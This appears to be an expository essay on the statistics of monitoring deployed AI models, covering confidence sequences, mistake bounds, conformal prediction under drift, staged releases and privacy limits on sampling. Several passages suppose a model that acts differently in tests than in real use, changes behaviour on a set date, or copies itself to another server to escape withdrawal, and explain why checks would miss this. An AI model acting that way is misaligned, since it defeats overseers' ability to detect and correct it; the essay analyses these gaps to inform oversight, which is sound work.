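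Formulas that adapt to the variance in the data give much tighter limits when failures are rare. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) restates one by Howard and colleagues. After 3,000 checks with no failures, that formula gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate, three times the limit from a failure-free sample of fixed size.

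This guarantee still covers only average past behaviour. The model could fail on all 1,000 records in the latest batch and raise the average failure rate over 3,000 batches by only 0.03 percentage points. If the operator grades every record instead, she knows the exact number of past failures, and the sequence covers the average of the model's failure probabilities up to that point. The sequence does not cover the model's next action in either case.

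Auditors of a single finished file can use confidence sequences to stop early. In an example from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 61 draws from an urn of 650 green balls and 350 red ones were enough to conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls were green. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) notes that the same approach can speed up vote audits.

### Mistake bounds

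Online learning is a branch of learning theory that studies predictions made one at a time, where the learner finds out the right answer after each one. It needs no assumption about where the cases come from, and an opponent may even choose them. A mistake bound limits the total number of wrong predictions, however long the sequence is.

One simple method is to keep a list of candidate rules, predict whatever most of them predict, and then remove every rule that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules. If the list starts with $M$ rules and one of them is always right, the method makes at most $\log_2 M$ mistakes, or 19 for a million rules.

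Suppose an overseer uses this method to predict when a model will refuse a request. Her list contains the six different rules from the steady and switching classes, so she will make at most two mistakes. But tests can't separate "refuse if harmful" from the rule that refuses harmful requests in tests and harmless ones in real use. However many tests she watches, one of her two mistakes may therefore come on the first real request. The bound limits her total mistakes, past and future, but she can't use it to know whether her next prediction is right. It also doesn't limit the model's failures, which can happen any number of times if she predicts them correctly.

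For infinite classes, the counterpart of $\log_2 M$ is the Littlestone dimension, the depth of the largest complete tree of yes/no questions in which every path of answers fits some rule in the class. No learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than this. The dimension can be infinite even when the VC dimension is 1, for example for rules that output "yes" below some cut-off on a line. An opponent who always asks about the middle of the range where the cut-off could still lie can make every prediction wrong.

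Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply mistake bounds to a language model's response to a restricted request. They treat each token as a prediction and count a mistake whenever the token departs from the safest response the model could give. If the model learned as efficiently as possible, its mistake bound would be the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can approximate that dimension to within a constant factor in polynomial time. They conclude that nobody can predict whether a response will be safe until the model has generated it and someone has inspected it.

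The researchers see this as an advantage, because an attacker who can only send prompts and look up individual tokens faces the same difficulty. The protection fails if the attacker already knows the safe response. In a few trials, they put a paper containing the desired sentence into the prompt, and models from OpenAI and Google began their answers with that sentence, as predicted.

The hardness of computing a mistake bound is weak evidence that a model is unpredictable. The hardness result concerns the worst case over all classes of responses, and a language model doesn't run the optimal learning method. A safe answer can also count as many mistakes because it is worded differently. Even if the mistake bound is intractable, a random sample of finished responses is enough to estimate how often a model fails.

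Spelda and Stritecky connect their result to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's defence of induction. Schurz recommends methods that learn from the past errors of all available predictors. The average error of such a method approaches that of the best predictor in hindsight, even if no predictor is always right. Because this guarantee is relative to the available predictors, the method may miss a model's change of behaviour if they all miss it.

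### Conformal prediction when data drift

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee about the next interaction. Suppose an operator scores each of the last 999 interactions for how harmful it was and uses the 950th smallest score as a threshold. If the 999 interactions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely, the next score is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. The method doesn't limit how far above the threshold the score can be.

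Exchangeability is weaker than i.i.d., but it fails when behaviour changes over time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much of the guarantee remains. The operator gives each past record $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and uses a weighted threshold. The probability that the next score stays within the threshold then falls short of 95% by at most

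$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence and the same sequence with record $i$ and the next case swapped. For independent records, $d_i$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of record $i$ and the next case.

Suppose that distance is 0.01 for the latest 99 records and 0.10 for the 900 older ones. With equal weights, the error term is up to 18 points, which lowers the guarantee from 95% to 77%. If the operator ignores the older records, the error term is 2 points. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. However, weighting reduces the effective sample size, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*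 (2021) warns that this makes the actual coverage more variable.

The operator can't choose good weights without some idea of how fast behaviour drifts. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the two distributions' densities. If the past records are laboratory tests and the model can easily recognise them, the error term can come close to 100 points, and subtracting that from 95% leaves no guarantee. Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper version that depends only on the distributions of the scores, but nobody can measure how those differ in deployment until the model is deployed.

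### Harm before evidence

With any check on real use, users may suffer failures before anyone counts them. The gambler's alarm usually needs two sampled failures. If one record in 1,000 is checked and the model fails on 1% of uses, the alarm has an even chance of sounding within about 170 checks. By then, the model will have been used about 170,000 times and failed about 1,700 times. At a failure rate of 19%, an even chance takes only about nine checks, but the number of failures is about the same. Checking one record in ten would reduce that number to about 17. Smaller increases in harm generally take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay is inversely related to the size of the increase.

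A staged release limits the damage. If the developer first allows 1,000 uses and grades all of them, a model with a 19% failure rate causes about 190 failures instead of the 1.9 million it would cause in 10 million uses. This assumes that the first users' losses are tolerable, that the grader catches failures before the next stage begins, and that later users resemble the first ones. The model must also be unable to tell a trial from a full release. If it fails only in a situation that arises once in a million uses, there is about a 90% chance that the situation never arises in a trial of 100,000 uses.

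### Disasters too rare to sample

Grading 9.5 million records to rule out a single disaster is impractical. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* points to a more fundamental limit. If the possible harm has no upper bound, sampling can't bound the expected harm from unseen failures, because an event too unlikely to detect could be arbitrarily harmful.

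An operator can respond by restricting what the model can do. If no single failure can cost more than 1,000 dollars, a failure rate below 0.1% keeps the expected cost below one dollar per use. The operator can also sample only the records where a disaster could happen. If 100,000 of the 10 million records involve a tool that could do serious harm, and a random sample of 3,000 of those contains no failures, the upper bound on failures among the 100,000 is about 100. Both methods assume that the operator knows every way the model could cause a disaster, and neither covers a new way that the model finds.

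### Records that testers can't read

Privacy may prevent testers from sampling all use uniformly. OpenAI's replays, for example, used only conversations from users who had allowed this use. If a fifth of users refuse, finding no failures in a sample from the rest doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate among those who refused, who may use the model for different things.

A developer could run an automatic grader on the sampled records inside its own systems and release only the verdicts. An outside auditor could choose the record numbers after the developer has committed to a fixed file, so that the developer can't influence the draw. The auditor would still have to trust that the file is complete and that the grader works. This arrangement helps only if users or the law allow automatic grading.

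### From past records to future behaviour

If a random sample of last month's records contains no failures, it limits how many failures that month is likely to have had. Applying that limit to next month also requires assuming that the model, its users and its surroundings will stay similar enough. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe statistical inference as deduction from data and assumptions, and argue that the analyst should then check those assumptions against further evidence. Here that evidence comes from next month's records, so a model that changes its behaviour on a certain date will pass every check made before then.

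The usual response is to keep checking. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes monitors that ignore harmless changes and raise an alarm only when the risk rises by more than a set amount. But a long good record can delay the alarm. After 3,000 clean checks, the gambler has almost nothing left and would need 14 failures in a row to reach 20 dollars. Methods for detecting change avoid this by looking for a shift that may have begun recently. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how these methods must trade off false alarms against delay.

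Updates to the model raise a similar problem. According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), earlier monitors of this type were valid only for one fixed model, but operators change their systems all the time. The paper's alarm covers a series of versions by testing whether each one stays within its certified error rate. Each new version therefore needs its own certificate, based on data that represent its use.

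Continued checking also relies on the operator still being able to withdraw the model when a check finds a problem. That is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but less reasonable for an agent that has already copied itself to another company's server.
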